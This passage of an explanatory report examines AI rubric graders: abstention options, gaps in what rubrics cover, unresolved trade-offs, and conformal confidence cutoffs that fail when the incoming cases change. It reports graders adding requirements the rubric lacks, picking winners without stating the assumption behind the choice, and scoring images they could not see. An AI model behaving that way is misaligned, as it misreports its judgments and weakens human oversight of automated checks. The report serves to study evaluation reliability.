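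The other test took familiar questions and removed the correct option without adding "none of the above". Every remaining option was wrong, so the right response was to abstain. The full SHIFT-JEV system abstained on 40.0 percent of the questions with the smaller model and 41.3 percent with the larger. The larger model's abstention rate varied widely across its three versions, at 72, 14 and 38 percent. Saeed and colleagues conclude that systems may need a dedicated "none of the above" mechanism.

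The distance check flagged none of these questions because the system computes the embedding only from the question's text, which had not changed. The check would also miss a rubric that lacks a criterion for an ordinary purchase, since the embedding describes the purchase and not the rubric's criteria.

### Why distance stayed out of the risk score

SHIFT-JEV uses a risk score to determine whether to answer. The score estimates the chance of a mistake from signals such as how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the options. An earlier version also included a case's distance from familiar cases. That version set the weight of each signal using examples from two practice tasks that differed from the training tasks, and it rated distant cases as likely to go wrong.

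That was true of the bank requests, but not of some easy new requests or of general-knowledge questions that looked familiar and still got confident wrong answers. A score based on distance alone was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. It reached 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Saeed and colleagues therefore used distance only for routing. If a case lies beyond the 95th percentile of distances for every known kind of case, the system treats it as unknown and can require a lower risk score before answering. The cutoff for unknown cases is the stricter of two, one set on familiar tasks and the other on the practice tasks. In practice this changed little, because the familiar-task cutoff was often the stricter one and unknown cases were then held to the same standard as all others.

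The researchers counted how often each method exceeded the target error rate of 10 percent on the questions it answered. They ran 27 tests per model, covering nine changed conditions for each of three versions of the model. They left out questions with no correct option.

| Rule for deciding when to answer | Tests over the target (smaller / larger model) | Average share answered (smaller / larger model) |
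|---|---|---|
| Learned uncertainty score | 5 / 3 | 38% / 56% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV, with routing by distance | 4 / 6 | 33% / 60% |
| Probability of the top option | 15 / 5 | 43% / 56% |
| Conformal prediction sets | 14 / 9 | 54% / 74% |

The researchers checked the cutoffs for the first three rules on separate cases with known answers. Conformal prediction builds a set of plausible options meant to include the correct one 90 percent of the time, and the model answered only if the set contained one option. The learned score probably did better than the top option's probability because it also used the number of options, and a probability of 0.6 means something different with two options than with 77.

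Removing routing from the full system left its counts at 4 and 6. Applying the stricter cutoff to every case, familiar or not, reduced them to 3 and 2, but the larger model then answered 53 percent of questions instead of 60. Saeed and colleagues noticed this rule only after seeing the results. All the counts are rough because the tests reuse the same questions.

### Watching a stream of decisions

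Distance was much more useful for detecting a change in the incoming cases. When the researchers switched a stream of familiar questions to a new subject, or to the set of requests in which half fit no type, a running total of the distances raised an alarm in 97 or 98 percent of streams, usually within about a dozen cases.

It failed when only the proportions of the correct answers changed, as when one news topic became far more common than the others. Each story still looked ordinary, so methods based on distance or confidence noticed at most 1 percent of these changes. A simple count of the model's answers worked far better. It compares the number of times each answer appears among the latest 50 decisions, $O_j$, with the number expected from earlier records, $E_j$:

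$$\chi^2 = \sum_j \frac{(O_j - E_j)^2}{E_j}$$

Suppose a rubric item is normally met in 40 of 50 purchases, but in only 30 of the latest 50. The statistic is 10²/40 + 10²/10 = 12.5, well above 3.84, the value it would exceed by chance 5 percent of the time. In the experiment, this kind of test caught 95 percent of the changed streams for the smaller model and 99 percent for the larger, after about 36 cases. It also raised false alarms in 6 percent of unchanged streams for the smaller model and 10 percent for the larger. It would not help with the carton contract, because that contract meets all six items, as a good one-off purchase does.

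Once a new kind of case is known and has correct answers, SHIFT-JEV can retrain its model on it, keeping the update only if accuracy clearly improves. With this method, the smaller model reached 70.5 percent accuracy across old and new tasks, compared with 68.1 percent for the best existing method. The larger model scored 0.4 to 1.4 points below the other methods because the system rejected some small but useful improvements.

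### An unusual purchase and a familiar-looking contract

Whether a case is unusual and whether the rubric fails to cover it are separate questions, as two more invented purchases show. First, the company buys a grand piano for its lobby. Its past orders are for cartons, tape and pallets, so the piano lies far beyond the 95th percentile. But the checklist still works well here. The agent states the need and the budget, compares three dealers, checks their records, ranks their offers by the company's priorities, and names someone to receive the piano. The price is fixed and the terms are final. A reviewer who gets the flag will spend a few minutes on it and find nothing wrong with the score.

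Next, suppose a regular supplier slips the 40-word clause about later changes into its usual 4,000-word order form for cartons. SHIFT-JEV's embedding is an average over the whole text, so the clause would contribute roughly one percent of it. The order would probably land among hundreds of ordinary carton orders and get no flag, although it is the purchase that needs one.

The company could measure the distance of each clause separately, but that creates many more chances for a false alarm. If an ordinary contract has 100 clauses and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being flagged, more than 99 percent of ordinary contracts will have at least one flag. To flag only 5 percent of ordinary contracts, the company would have to raise the cutoff for each clause to about the 99.95th percentile, which it could estimate only with thousands of past clauses. For a standard form, it would do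 better to compare the text with the previous version and read whatever changed.

A scope statement that describes how the purchase works, rather than what the company is buying, could also catch the clause. The classifier would then have to check whether the terms are final at signing, and an order for familiar cartons could fail that check. But a one-off purchase from a supplier under sanctions would pass it and look like every other order. Grading is the last chance to catch that problem before approval, if the grader notices it and can report that no rubric item covers it.

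## Letting a grader report that the rubric does not settle a case

Many graders have no way to report that the rubric does not settle a case. The prompt in *RuACT* (2026), a paper on training models with rubric scores, gives the grader a numbered list of criteria and requires a verdict of "present" or "not present" for each one. If a grader using this prompt noticed the clause about later changes in the carton contract, it would still have to return six verdicts and would have nowhere to mention the clause.

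### The verdicts on offer

Two other verdicts are common. "Not applicable" means the item doesn't concern the case, as when a software purchase involves no goods to receive. "Cannot assess" means the item applies but the grader lacks the evidence to judge it, as with the missing delivery record.

Rao and Callison-Burch's software offers "cannot assess" on yes-or-no criteria and "not applicable" on multiple-choice ones, but its prompts treat the two almost alike. Both are for cases the grader can't judge, such as those with missing attachments or garbled text. In the prompt, "cannot assess" is a verdict for insufficient evidence, marked "use rarely". A grader should not choose it when it can reasonably infer a verdict or when the work fails the criterion.

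This strictness makes sense because a grader that can easily decline to decide could avoid every hard decision. But a grader that follows the prompt will also try to fit an unusual case to the rubric's items.

### When items drop out of the score

By default, the scoring software skips any item that the grader can't assess, leaving it out of both the points earned and the points available. Suppose the purchasing agent renews the license for the company's accounting software, which only one firm sells. The agent stated the need, the date and the budget, so the grader marks the frame item as met. The grader reasonably decides that the other five items don't apply, because there are no rival offers to compare and no deliveries to check or receive. The score then depends on how the scoring software treats those five items.

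| Treatment of the five items | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Skip them | 1 / 1 | 1.00 |
| Give each half credit | (1 + 2.5) / 6 | 0.58 |
| Count each as zero | 1 / 6 | 0.17 |

With skipping, the license gets the same perfect score as a purchase that passed all six items. If the grader also abstained on the frame item, nothing would remain to score and the software would return 0, so one more abstention would move the license from the best possible score to the worst.

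A rubric with penalties can also give a score of 1 to an answer that has earned no points. This happens when only penalty items remain, because the formula then starts at 1 and subtracts for each fault. In the earlier medical example, an answer would score 1 if the grader couldn't assess the diagnosis or the follow-up test and found no wrong dose to penalize.

A simple remedy is to report how much of the rubric the grader actually used:

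$$\text{share assessed} = \frac{\text{weight of the items that received a verdict}}{\text{weight of all items}}$$

The license would then show a score of 1.00 based on 17 percent of the rubric. The five skipped items are also evidence, because a rubric that mostly doesn't apply was probably written for something else. Abstentions concentrated on one item across many cases suggest a problem with that item. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), for example, most of the language models' abstentions came from one collection of dialogues, and nearly all of those concerned one criterion, error recovery.

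### Whether graders abstain when they should

Counting abstentions helps only if graders abstain on the right cases. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) compared nine AI models with ten physicians as graders. They collected five answers to each of 3,800 medical questions. The physicians shared the grading, while each model graded every answer. Graders could mark an answer "correct" or "incorrect", or choose "abstain" if they lacked the expertise to judge it.

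The physicians abstained more often on harder questions. Their median rate rose from 2.68 percent on the easiest group to 13.74 percent on the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51 percent of the answers. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two that agreed most with the physicians, never abstained.

Some of this confidence may be justified, because a model can have more knowledge of specialties outside neurology than a neurologist does. But Gemini 3 Flash contradicted the physicians' majority verdict on about 12 percent of the answers in a shared set of 200 questions. The two models that abstained most also agreed least with the physicians, and one of them, Qwen3-4B, abstained more on the easiest questions than on the hardest. The researchers ran all the models at their lowest reasoning settings, so these rates may not hold at higher settings.

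Gemini 3 Flash made the opposite mistake in a chatbot test by Rao and Callison-Burch. One criterion asked how specific the chatbot's recommendations were, and according to the answer key it didn't apply to 9 of the 100 conversations. The model answered "not applicable" 16 times, and 10 of those answers were wrong. This test used an earlier version of the software than the one whose prompts are described above. How often a model abstains evidently depends heavily on the task and on how the prompt defines the option.

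Graders do better when it is obvious that evidence is missing. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had AI models give scores from 1 to 10 to answers to questions about images. The researchers then spoiled the items in various ways and let three of the graders reply "N/A" if an item was unclear, nonsensical or impossible to assess.

| Change to the item | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-Critic-7B |
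|---|---|---|---|
| Image replaced by a black one | 9% | 16% | 5% |
| Question deleted | 52% | 51% | 4% |
| Both | 87% | 96% | 20% |
| Unrelated question substituted | 0% | 23% | 19% |
| Unrelated image substituted | 4% | 45% | 9% |
| Changes that kept the meaning | 0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Across the first three rows, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL abstained about half the time. That is reasonable, since those items were missing something essential and the graders almost never abstained when the meaning was intact. The larger problem is the black images. GPT-5 mini still gave scores to 91 percent of these items, even though it couldn't see the pictures the answers were about, and on average its scores fell only about 12 percent of the way to the bottom of the scale.

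All these forms of abstention concern evidence or expertise. In the carton contract, the file is complete and every item is easy to judge, so even a grader that always used them correctly would not abstain on any item.

### Graders that add their own requirements

Some graders go beyond the rubric without being asked. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 human-labeled yes-or-no decisions about whether a research report or a coding agent's work satisfied a criterion.

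The researchers read through the strongest models' mistakes and found two main kinds. In one, the grader accepted partial evidence as fully meeting the criterion. In the other, which they call requirement expansion, the grader added a requirement that wasn't in the criterion, such as particular wording or an explanation. They don't report how common each kind was.

On RuVerBench, GPT-5.4 was the most accurate grader of coding work, but it often treated optional steps, or steps whose conditions had never arisen, as required. For example, if a criterion says that an agent must ask before deleting a file, and the agent deletes nothing, a grader limited to yes and no could easily fail the agent for not asking. A "not applicable" verdict would fit this case better. RuVerBench can't show how much that option would help, because it allowed only yes and no and excluded the roughly 6 percent of criteria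 that were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

Requirement expansion can occasionally make up for a bad rubric, as when a grader stretches an item to fail the carton contract, but a company can't count on this because one grader may invent a requirement that another never considers. Three of the best models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, made largely different mistakes, which overlapped by an average of 16 percent on research reports and 21 percent on coding.

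It is better to have the grader apply each item as written and record its other objections separately than to forbid it to add anything. A ban would make its verdicts more faithful to the rubric, but it would also suppress useful objections.

### A question about the whole case

That separate place could be one more question, which the grader answers after judging the items: does anything in this case lie outside every item and call for a different decision? Asking whether the decision would change keeps the grader from reporting harmless omissions, such as the color of the cartons. If the grader also had to quote the relevant passage, the purchasing staff could check its answer quickly.

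Tkachenko and colleagues use a similar question when they write rubrics. In one prompt, they list components an answer might lack and ask whether the current rubric would fail to penalize each omission. They also ask whether a response could fully satisfy a proposed criterion and still be wrong about the main question. Applied to a whole rubric, this second question is very close to the one the company needs to ask, which is whether a purchase could satisfy all six items and still be one we should refuse.

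But Tkachenko and colleagues ask these questions to revise the rubric before grading begins. A search of recent papers found no experiment that asks a grader the whole-case question, so nobody seems to have measured how often graders would catch a gap this way or how many false alarms they would raise.

Graders may report many gaps that don't exist. The language model that looked for defects in expert-written rubrics recognized only 18 percent of the undamaged ones as sound, and a grader asked to look for something missing may do no better. An experiment could delete a decisive criterion from some rubrics, leave others intact, and count how often graders report a gap in each group. Like the earlier tests with damaged rubrics, it would cover only criteria that somebody had already thought of.

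The question should probably go in a separate request, because graders do worse when they check several things at once. Peng and colleagues gave six models multiple criteria in a single request. With four or five criteria per request, every model became less accurate on coding work, often by more than ten percentage points. The whole-case question may be even harder, because the grader has to keep the entire rubric in mind while reading the entire case.

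### Unresolved trade-offs in TradeoffBench

The closest empirical evidence is about unresolved trade-offs, where the rubric lists the relevant criteria but not how to weigh them. In TradeoffBench, Pan and colleagues tested whether AI graders would report that a rubric didn't determine which of two answers was better.

The tasks were simple, such as adding numbers or converting units. Five yes-or-no criteria covered whether an answer was correct, complete, properly formatted, and concise, and whether it included a required word. In one example, both answers correctly compare 66 with 11, but only answer A is complete and only answer B is concise.

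The researchers gave the graders an explicit rule for comparing two answers, A and B. An answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If the two are the same on every criterion, they are equal. In all other cases the grader must reply "underdetermined", and it may not invent weights or pick the answer that wins on more criteria. To rule out misreading, the researchers withheld the answers in the main test and told the grader only whether, on each criterion, A alone passed, B alone passed, or the two were the same.

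Six models that answered without first reasoning step by step correctly judged all 2,855 cases with a clear winner or a tie. But they often picked a winner in the 1,345 conflicts too, at rates from 9 percent for Mistral-Small-24B to 81 percent for GLM-4-9B. Many of these choices changed when the researchers swapped the two answers, so they partly reflected the order of presentation. In 577 cases the models chose the same answer in both orders, and it was always the one that won more criteria, even though the rule prohibited deciding that way.

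Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem. In a second test that covered every possible pattern of results on the five criteria, three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments of conflicts. This test also allowed longer replies, but that doesn't explain the improvement, because models with reasoning off and the same length limit again made hundreds of choices that followed the majority of criteria.

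The graders then had to read the answers themselves. GPT-6.1-sol judged 200 conflicts, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never picked an unsupported winner. When the rubric left the trade-off unspecified, the model picked an unsupported winner in 176 of the 400 judgments, even though its own verdicts on the criteria showed a conflict every time. In 119 of those 176 judgments (29.8 percent of the 400), it didn't state the extra assumption that its choice required, for example that completeness matters more than concision. The two versions of the prompt also asked for different output formats, which may account for part of the difference.

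So a capable model can report that a rubric doesn't settle a case if the instructions define that outcome and require it. Without such instructions, it often settles the case itself without saying so. The effect of the instructions is encouraging for the whole-case question, which would also give the grader an explicit way to report a problem. But TradeoffBench graders could find each conflict by comparing five known verdicts, whereas to find a coverage gap they would have to think of something that isn't on the list.

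A grader can miss even a conflict among listed criteria if it judges those criteria differently from people. Pan and colleagues used 23 pairs of everyday chatbot answers in which four human raters all saw the same conflict. GPT-6.1-sol was given the explicit rule but still picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. It followed the rule correctly each time, because in its own verdicts on the criteria it found one answer ahead and no conflict to report.

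### Why a missing criterion can't enter the test

Pan and colleagues also describe a way to check by calculation whether a rubric supports a winner. For each criterion *k*, let $x_k$ be 1 if answer A alone passes, −1 if answer B alone passes, and 0 if they are the same. Let *W* be the set of all weightings that the rubric's owners would accept, where the weights in each add up to 1. A's lead over B then lies between

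$$\underline{u} = \min_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k \quad\text{and}\quad \overline{u} = \max_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k$$

If the lower end is above 0, A wins under every acceptable weighting. If the upper end is below 0, B does. Otherwise the rubric doesn't support a winner.

The earlier example, in which two weightings favor opposite answers, is about how to get to campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while answer B recommends one way and stays within 12 words. The first acceptable weighting gives A's two criteria 0.35 each and B's two 0.15 each, so A leads by 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.4. The second reverses the weights, so B leads by 0.4. Every weighting between these two is also acceptable, so the interval for A's lead runs from −0.4 to 0.4, and neither answer is a supported winner. If the owners decided that A's two criteria must together carry at least 0.6 of the weight,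 the lower end would rise to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and A would win.

The test handles uncertainty about the weights well, but it covers only the listed criteria. An unlisted criterion has no $x_k$, and since the listed weights add up to 1, its weight is effectively zero under every acceptable weighting.

Suppose the agent could have bought the cartons from its second-ranked supplier on fixed terms. That purchase would meet five of the six items but fail the reasoning item, which requires the agent to choose the top-ranked offer. The twelve-month contract meets all six, so it scores higher under any weighting that counts the reasoning item. The test would show solid support for the contract, and an agent that chose the other offer to keep control of the terms would lose a point.

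Human ratings may contain traces of such unlisted considerations. In the MultiPref dataset, people compared pairs of AI answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also chose an overall winner. Pan and colleagues examined 2,707 comparisons in which, by the rater's own scores, one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. In 16 of them (0.6 percent), the rater preferred the other answer overall. In HUMAINE, a dataset with four criteria, this happened in 196 of 22,437 such comparisons (0.9 percent).

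Something outside the criteria may have swayed these raters, although some of them may have made a mistake. The rates are reassuringly low, but the criteria were very broad, and a narrow list like the carton rubric leaves out far more. The rates may also be low because people who score the criteria and choose a winner at the same time can adjust one to fit the other.

### How much an unlisted criterion would have to weigh

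The test can't find a missing criterion, but a small extension of it shows how important such a criterion would have to be to change the result. The extension is only an illustration and does not come from Pan and colleagues.

Suppose A leads by a margin *m* on the listed criteria, and an unlisted criterion deserves a share *w* of the total weight. The listed criteria then share the remaining 1 − *w*, which shrinks A's lead to (1 − *w*)*m*. In the worst case for A, only B satisfies the unlisted criterion, and A loses a further *w*. A still wins if

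$$(1-w)\,m - w > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad w < \frac{m}{1+m}$$

For the travel answers under the first weighting, *m* is 0.4, so A's win is safe only if the unlisted criterion should get less than 0.4/1.4, or about 0.286, of the weight. If several weightings are acceptable, *m* should be the lower end of the interval. Even when A alone passes every listed criterion and *m* is 1, an unlisted criterion worth more than half the weight could reverse the result.

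With equal weights, the carton contract leads the fixed-terms purchase by 1/6. The limit is then (1/6)/(7/6), or 1/7, which is the weight of a seventh equal item. If the purchasing staff added control over later terms as that item, the two would tie at 6 out of 7. The safer fixed-terms purchase would score higher only if the staff gave the new item more weight than each of the others.

The company usually grades one purchase at a time against a pass mark, which makes the rubric even more lenient. With a pass mark of 0.8, the contract would still pass with its score of 6/7, or about 0.86. The new item would need more than a fifth of the total weight to make the contract fail. A purchasing manager who would refuse to sign the contract at any price is applying a veto, and then the limit no longer protects any lead, however large.

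## Confidence thresholds and where their guarantees stop

Graders rarely abstain on their own, but the people who run them can measure a grader's confidence in each verdict and withhold the verdicts that fall below a cutoff. If they have human verdicts on enough past cases, they can choose the cutoff so that the remaining verdicts will agree with people at a stated rate. This guarantee depends on new cases resembling the past ones.

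### Where the confidence comes from

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so the simplest measure of confidence is the probability of the answer it gave. If it assigns 0.93 to "met" and 0.07 to "unmet", its confidence is 0.93. One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask it the same question many times and see how often the answer changes.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, added a method called simulated annotators. Their graders compared two texts and picked the better one. The prompt shows the model a few comparisons that one person has already made and asks which text that person would prefer in the new case. The researchers repeat this for *N* people and average the probabilities:

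$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, \text{examples from person } j)$$

If the five simulated people prefer text A with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.7, the verdict is A and the confidence is 0.75.

The researchers tested these measures with GPT-4-turbo on a set of chatbot answers. Calibration error is the average gap between the grader's confidence and how often people agreed with its verdicts. The last column shows how well the confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

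| Measure of confidence | Calibration error | Separating right from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| Stated number | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| Simulated annotators with random choices | 0.113 | 0.705 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 |

In the third row, the examples used coin flips in place of the people's choices, and most of the improvement remained. So on this test, more of the improvement came from averaging over several different prompts than from imitating particular people.

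No measure is best everywhere. Jung and colleagues found that sampling 20 chains of reasoning from a small model usually worked worse than simulated annotators. But in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026), repeated sampling was the best of six measures on seven of eight datasets, covering tasks such as answering questions and extracting names. For comparisons, *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows the grader the two answers in both orders and averages the probabilities. With one mid-sized model, this method scored 0.777 on a chatbot benchmark, against 0.600 for simulated annotators. Stated confidence scored between 0.450 and 0.502 across the paper's four models and three benchmarks, which is no better than guessing.

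### Choosing the cutoff

Jung and colleagues call their approach selective evaluation. The grader's verdict counts only if its confidence is at least λ. The user picks a tolerable rate of disagreement with people, α, and a tolerable chance δ that the calibration set misleads. The aim is a cutoff for which

$$P(\text{grader disagrees with human} \mid c(x) \ge \lambda) \le \alpha$$

holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

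Suppose our company has 400 past purchases that a purchasing manager approved or refused, and the grader judges the same purchases based on their rubric scores. The company wants at most 10 percent disagreement between the manager and the grader, with 90 percent confidence. It tries four cutoffs, starting with the strictest.

| Cutoff | Verdicts accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | 90% upper bound |
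|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 0.063 |
| 0.95 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 0.076 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 0.088 |
| 0.85 | 260 | 21 | 8.1% | 0.107 |

The observed rate could be lucky, so the method uses an upper bound. For *k* disagreements among *n* accepted verdicts, the bound is the highest true rate at which a result this good would still turn up with probability δ:

$$R^+ = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

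Bin(*n*, *R*) is the number of disagreements in *n* independent verdicts when each verdict has probability *R* of being a disagreement. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives the same bound as BetaInv(1 − δ; *k* + 1, *n* − *k*), which most spreadsheets can compute. For 12 disagreements in 200 verdicts, the bound is about 0.088. The company could have had at most 14 disagreements and kept the bound under 10 percent. Even with no disagreements, it would need 22 accepted verdicts to meet that limit.

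The company tests the cutoffs in a fixed order, stops at the first one that fails, 0.85, and uses the last one that passed, 0.90. If it instead tried many cutoffs and kept whichever looked best, it would sometimes pick a bad one that did well by chance. With a fixed order, it picks a bad cutoff only if the first bad one it reaches passes by chance, which has probability at most δ.

A looser guarantee allows graders to accept more verdicts. In *SCOPE*, Badshah and colleagues require only that the number of disagreements be at least one less than the target rate times the number of accepted verdicts. With 200 accepted verdicts and a 10 percent target, that permits 19 disagreements. But this guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a company with an unlucky set may exceed its target. Averaged over 1,000 random splits of their data, disagreement was 9.7 to 9.9 percent for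 a 10 percent target. The graders accepted 25 to 98 percent of the comparisons, depending on the model and the benchmark.

### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger grader

At a cutoff of 0.90, half of the company's past purchases get no accepted verdict. Jung and colleagues pass such cases to a stronger and more expensive grader, and then to a third. If the last grader isn't confident either, the system abstains. The researchers set each grader's cutoff using the calibration cases that the earlier graders passed along, and divide δ by the number of graders. With three graders and a δ of 10 percent, each cutoff has at most a 3.3 percent chance of missing the target disagreement rate. The cascade's overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the graders' rates, so it stays within the target if each grader's rate does.

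In 2024 the cascade ran from Mistral-7B through GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4-turbo. The researchers split their data 1,000 times into a calibration set of 500 cases and a test set. On summaries of online posts, with a target of 90 percent agreement, the cascade met the target in 90.8 percent of the splits and gave a verdict on 55.7 percent of the cases. Accepting GPT-4-turbo's verdict whenever its confidence reached 0.9 covered 89.6 percent of the cases but met the target in only 42.0 percent of the splits. Choosing GPT-4-turbo's cutoff from the observed rate, without the upper bound, met the target in 47.5 percent. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85 percent, the cascade met the target in 91.0 percent of the splits, and GPT-4-turbo supplied only 17.5 percent of the accepted verdicts.

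The second step can also be a search for evidence. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues have an uncertain grader search the web and judge again, then send any case that remains uncertain to human review. This would suit the purchase whose file lacks a delivery record. It would not help with the carton contract, because a confident first verdict never reaches the second step, and a stronger grader might well make the same mistake.

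### Conformal methods for single criteria

*Trust or Escalate* and *SCOPE* are about choosing between two answers. Other researchers have applied related statistical techniques, called conformal methods, to scores and rubric verdicts. These methods compare a new case with calibration cases whose correct answers are known.

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned a grader's rating into an interval meant to contain the human rating 90 percent of the time. The intervals often achieved that rate by being very wide. For answers to one set of reasoning questions, a standard method's intervals averaged 3.53 points wide on a scale from 1 to 5. Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, combines the intervals of several graders, giving more weight to graders with a better record, and then recalibrates the result.

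Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, work with individual criteria. They put each criterion to the grader in six different wordings and take the majority verdict. The share of "met" answers indicates how stable the verdict is. On a calibration set of about 2,000 verdicts with known answers, they record $s_i$, the distance between that share and the correct answer (1 or 0). For a new verdict, *s* is the distance between the share and the majority verdict, and its weight is

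$$w = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

where *n* is the number of calibration verdicts. If all six wordings give the same verdict, *s* is 0 and the weight is 1. If five of six do, *s* is 1/6. Suppose 399 of 1,999 calibration verdicts were at least that far from the correct answer. The weight is then 400/2,000, or 0.2. A theorem limits how often the method discounts good verdicts: the probability that a verdict is correct and still gets a weight of 0.2 or less is at most 20 percent.

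With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the grader, this weighting raised accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 78.0 to 80.2 percent on RubricBench, and from 62.5 to 75.9 percent on a hard set of instruction-following tasks. It also produced better training rewards. But when a model instead of people wrote the RubricBench rubrics, accuracy was 50.1 percent with equal weights and 51.5 percent with the new ones, because better weights could not make up for bad criteria.

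They cannot help with the carton contract either, since it meets all six items under every wording. The weighting can even make doubtful cases harder to find. If a purchase clearly meets five items and fails the sixth in five of six wordings, its score is 5/5.2, or 0.96, compared with 0.83 under equal weights. The higher score nearly hides a doubtful failure that a company looking for cases to review would want to see.

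### When a new kind of purchase arrives

Return to the cutoff of 0.90, with 12 disagreements in 200 and an upper bound of 0.088. Suppose the true disagreement rate on ordinary purchases really is 6 percent. Then twelve-month contracts that let the supplier's agent change the terms start to arrive, and soon they make up 5 percent of the accepted verdicts. The grader confidently approves every one, and the purchasing manager would refuse every one. The new disagreement rate is

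$$0.95 \times 0.06 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.107$$

The company has missed its 10 percent target, and the grader's confidence has not changed. If the true rate on ordinary purchases had been 8.8 percent, the highest the bound allows, the total would be 13.4 percent.

With the 6 percent rate, the new contracts push the company over its target only once they exceed about 4.3 percent of accepted verdicts. Below that, the company meets its target even though the grader gets every one of these contracts wrong. The guarantee limits the average error rate across all accepted verdicts, not the error rate for any particular kind of purchase.

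The theorem assumes exchangeability, meaning that new cases are drawn in the same way as the calibration cases. If that were true here, nobody could tell the old purchases from the new ones after shuffling them together. But the 400 past purchases included no contracts with changeable terms, so anyone could pick out the new ones. The theorem therefore no longer applied, even though the company's arithmetic was right.

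Some changes between calibration and testing do no harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from others, and it still met its target in more than 90 percent of runs at every level they tried. However, they changed only the chatbots and kept the task the same.

Kotte made a bigger change by setting cutoffs on one dataset and using them on another. The error rate exceeded the 10 percent target in 14 of 16 runs. These were hard tests, because the models were wrong on at least 40 percent of the new cases. If a model's error rate is μ, any method that meets a target of α must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the cases, which is a third when μ is 40 percent and α is 10 percent. The tasks were data extraction and question answering rather than grading, but conformal prediction also often missed its target when Saeed and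 colleagues tested SHIFT-JEV's decision models under changed conditions.

Adjusting the cutoff as feedback comes in can handle gradual change. In one of Kotte's tests, it reduced the number of settings that missed the target from 15 of 25 to 1. However, Kotte proves that no procedure can guarantee the target under arbitrary change if it gets feedback only on the cases it accepted. For that guarantee, a company would also need someone to supply the right answers for the cases the procedure withheld.

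Estimates of a grader's overall pass rate have a similar weakness. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the share of cases a grader passes, *p*, using the share of good cases it passes, $q_1$, and the share of bad cases it fails, $q_0$:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This remains valid if good purchases become rarer, as long as $q_0$ and $q_1$ stay the same. The new contracts are bad purchases that the grader always approves, so they lower $q_0$. Suppose the grader approves 70 percent of purchases, and calibration gave a $q_1$ of 0.9 and a $q_0$ of 0.7. The formula estimates that 67 percent of the purchases are good. If enough of these contracts arrive to bring $q_0$ down to 0.5, the true figure is 50 percent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that even moderate differences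 of this kind between the AI models under evaluation can seriously distort the results.

### Whether calibration carries over between domains

The company might hope to apply what it has learned about its grader's confidence on ordinary purchases to other cases. Afrin and Shihab tested this idea on a large scale in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (September 2026). They had 13 AI graders state the probability that an answer was correct, in eight domains including mathematics, programming and summarization. In each domain, they fitted a correction to those probabilities. For example, if a grader is right only 80 percent of the time when it states 0.95, the correction lowers 0.95 to 0.8. They then applied each correction to the other domains, for 1,176 transfers in all.

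The main results cover 448 transfers with eight small graders. The table shows how often a correction made the grader's probabilities less accurate. Temperature scaling adjusts one parameter and Platt scaling adjusts two.

| Type of correction | Fitted on another domain | Fitted on 16 labeled cases from the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

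Corrections borrowed from another domain still helped these graders on average, but the graders' original probabilities were poor. For four somewhat larger graders that started with better probabilities, borrowed Platt scaling made the probabilities worse in 55 percent of transfers. Each domain had only 40 questions, so the result of any single transfer is noisy. The graders also judged whether answers were correct, not whether they met rubric criteria.

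Afrin and Shihab also asked whether a difference in accuracy between two domains predicts that a correction won't transfer. The correlation was weak (0.25) and could have been due to chance. It fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

Their proof shows why the company must collect new labels. If all the new cases look the same to the grader, its verdicts on them could be right a quarter of the time or three quarters of the time. No method can tell these two situations apart without labels, so it must report the same probability in both. That number will be off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

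Sixteen labels take little work to collect and usually improved the probabilities, but they are too few for the guarantee in *Trust or Escalate*, which needs at least 22 accepted verdicts for a 10 percent target. Either way, the company would first have to notice that the new contracts are a separate domain.

### What the grader is confident about

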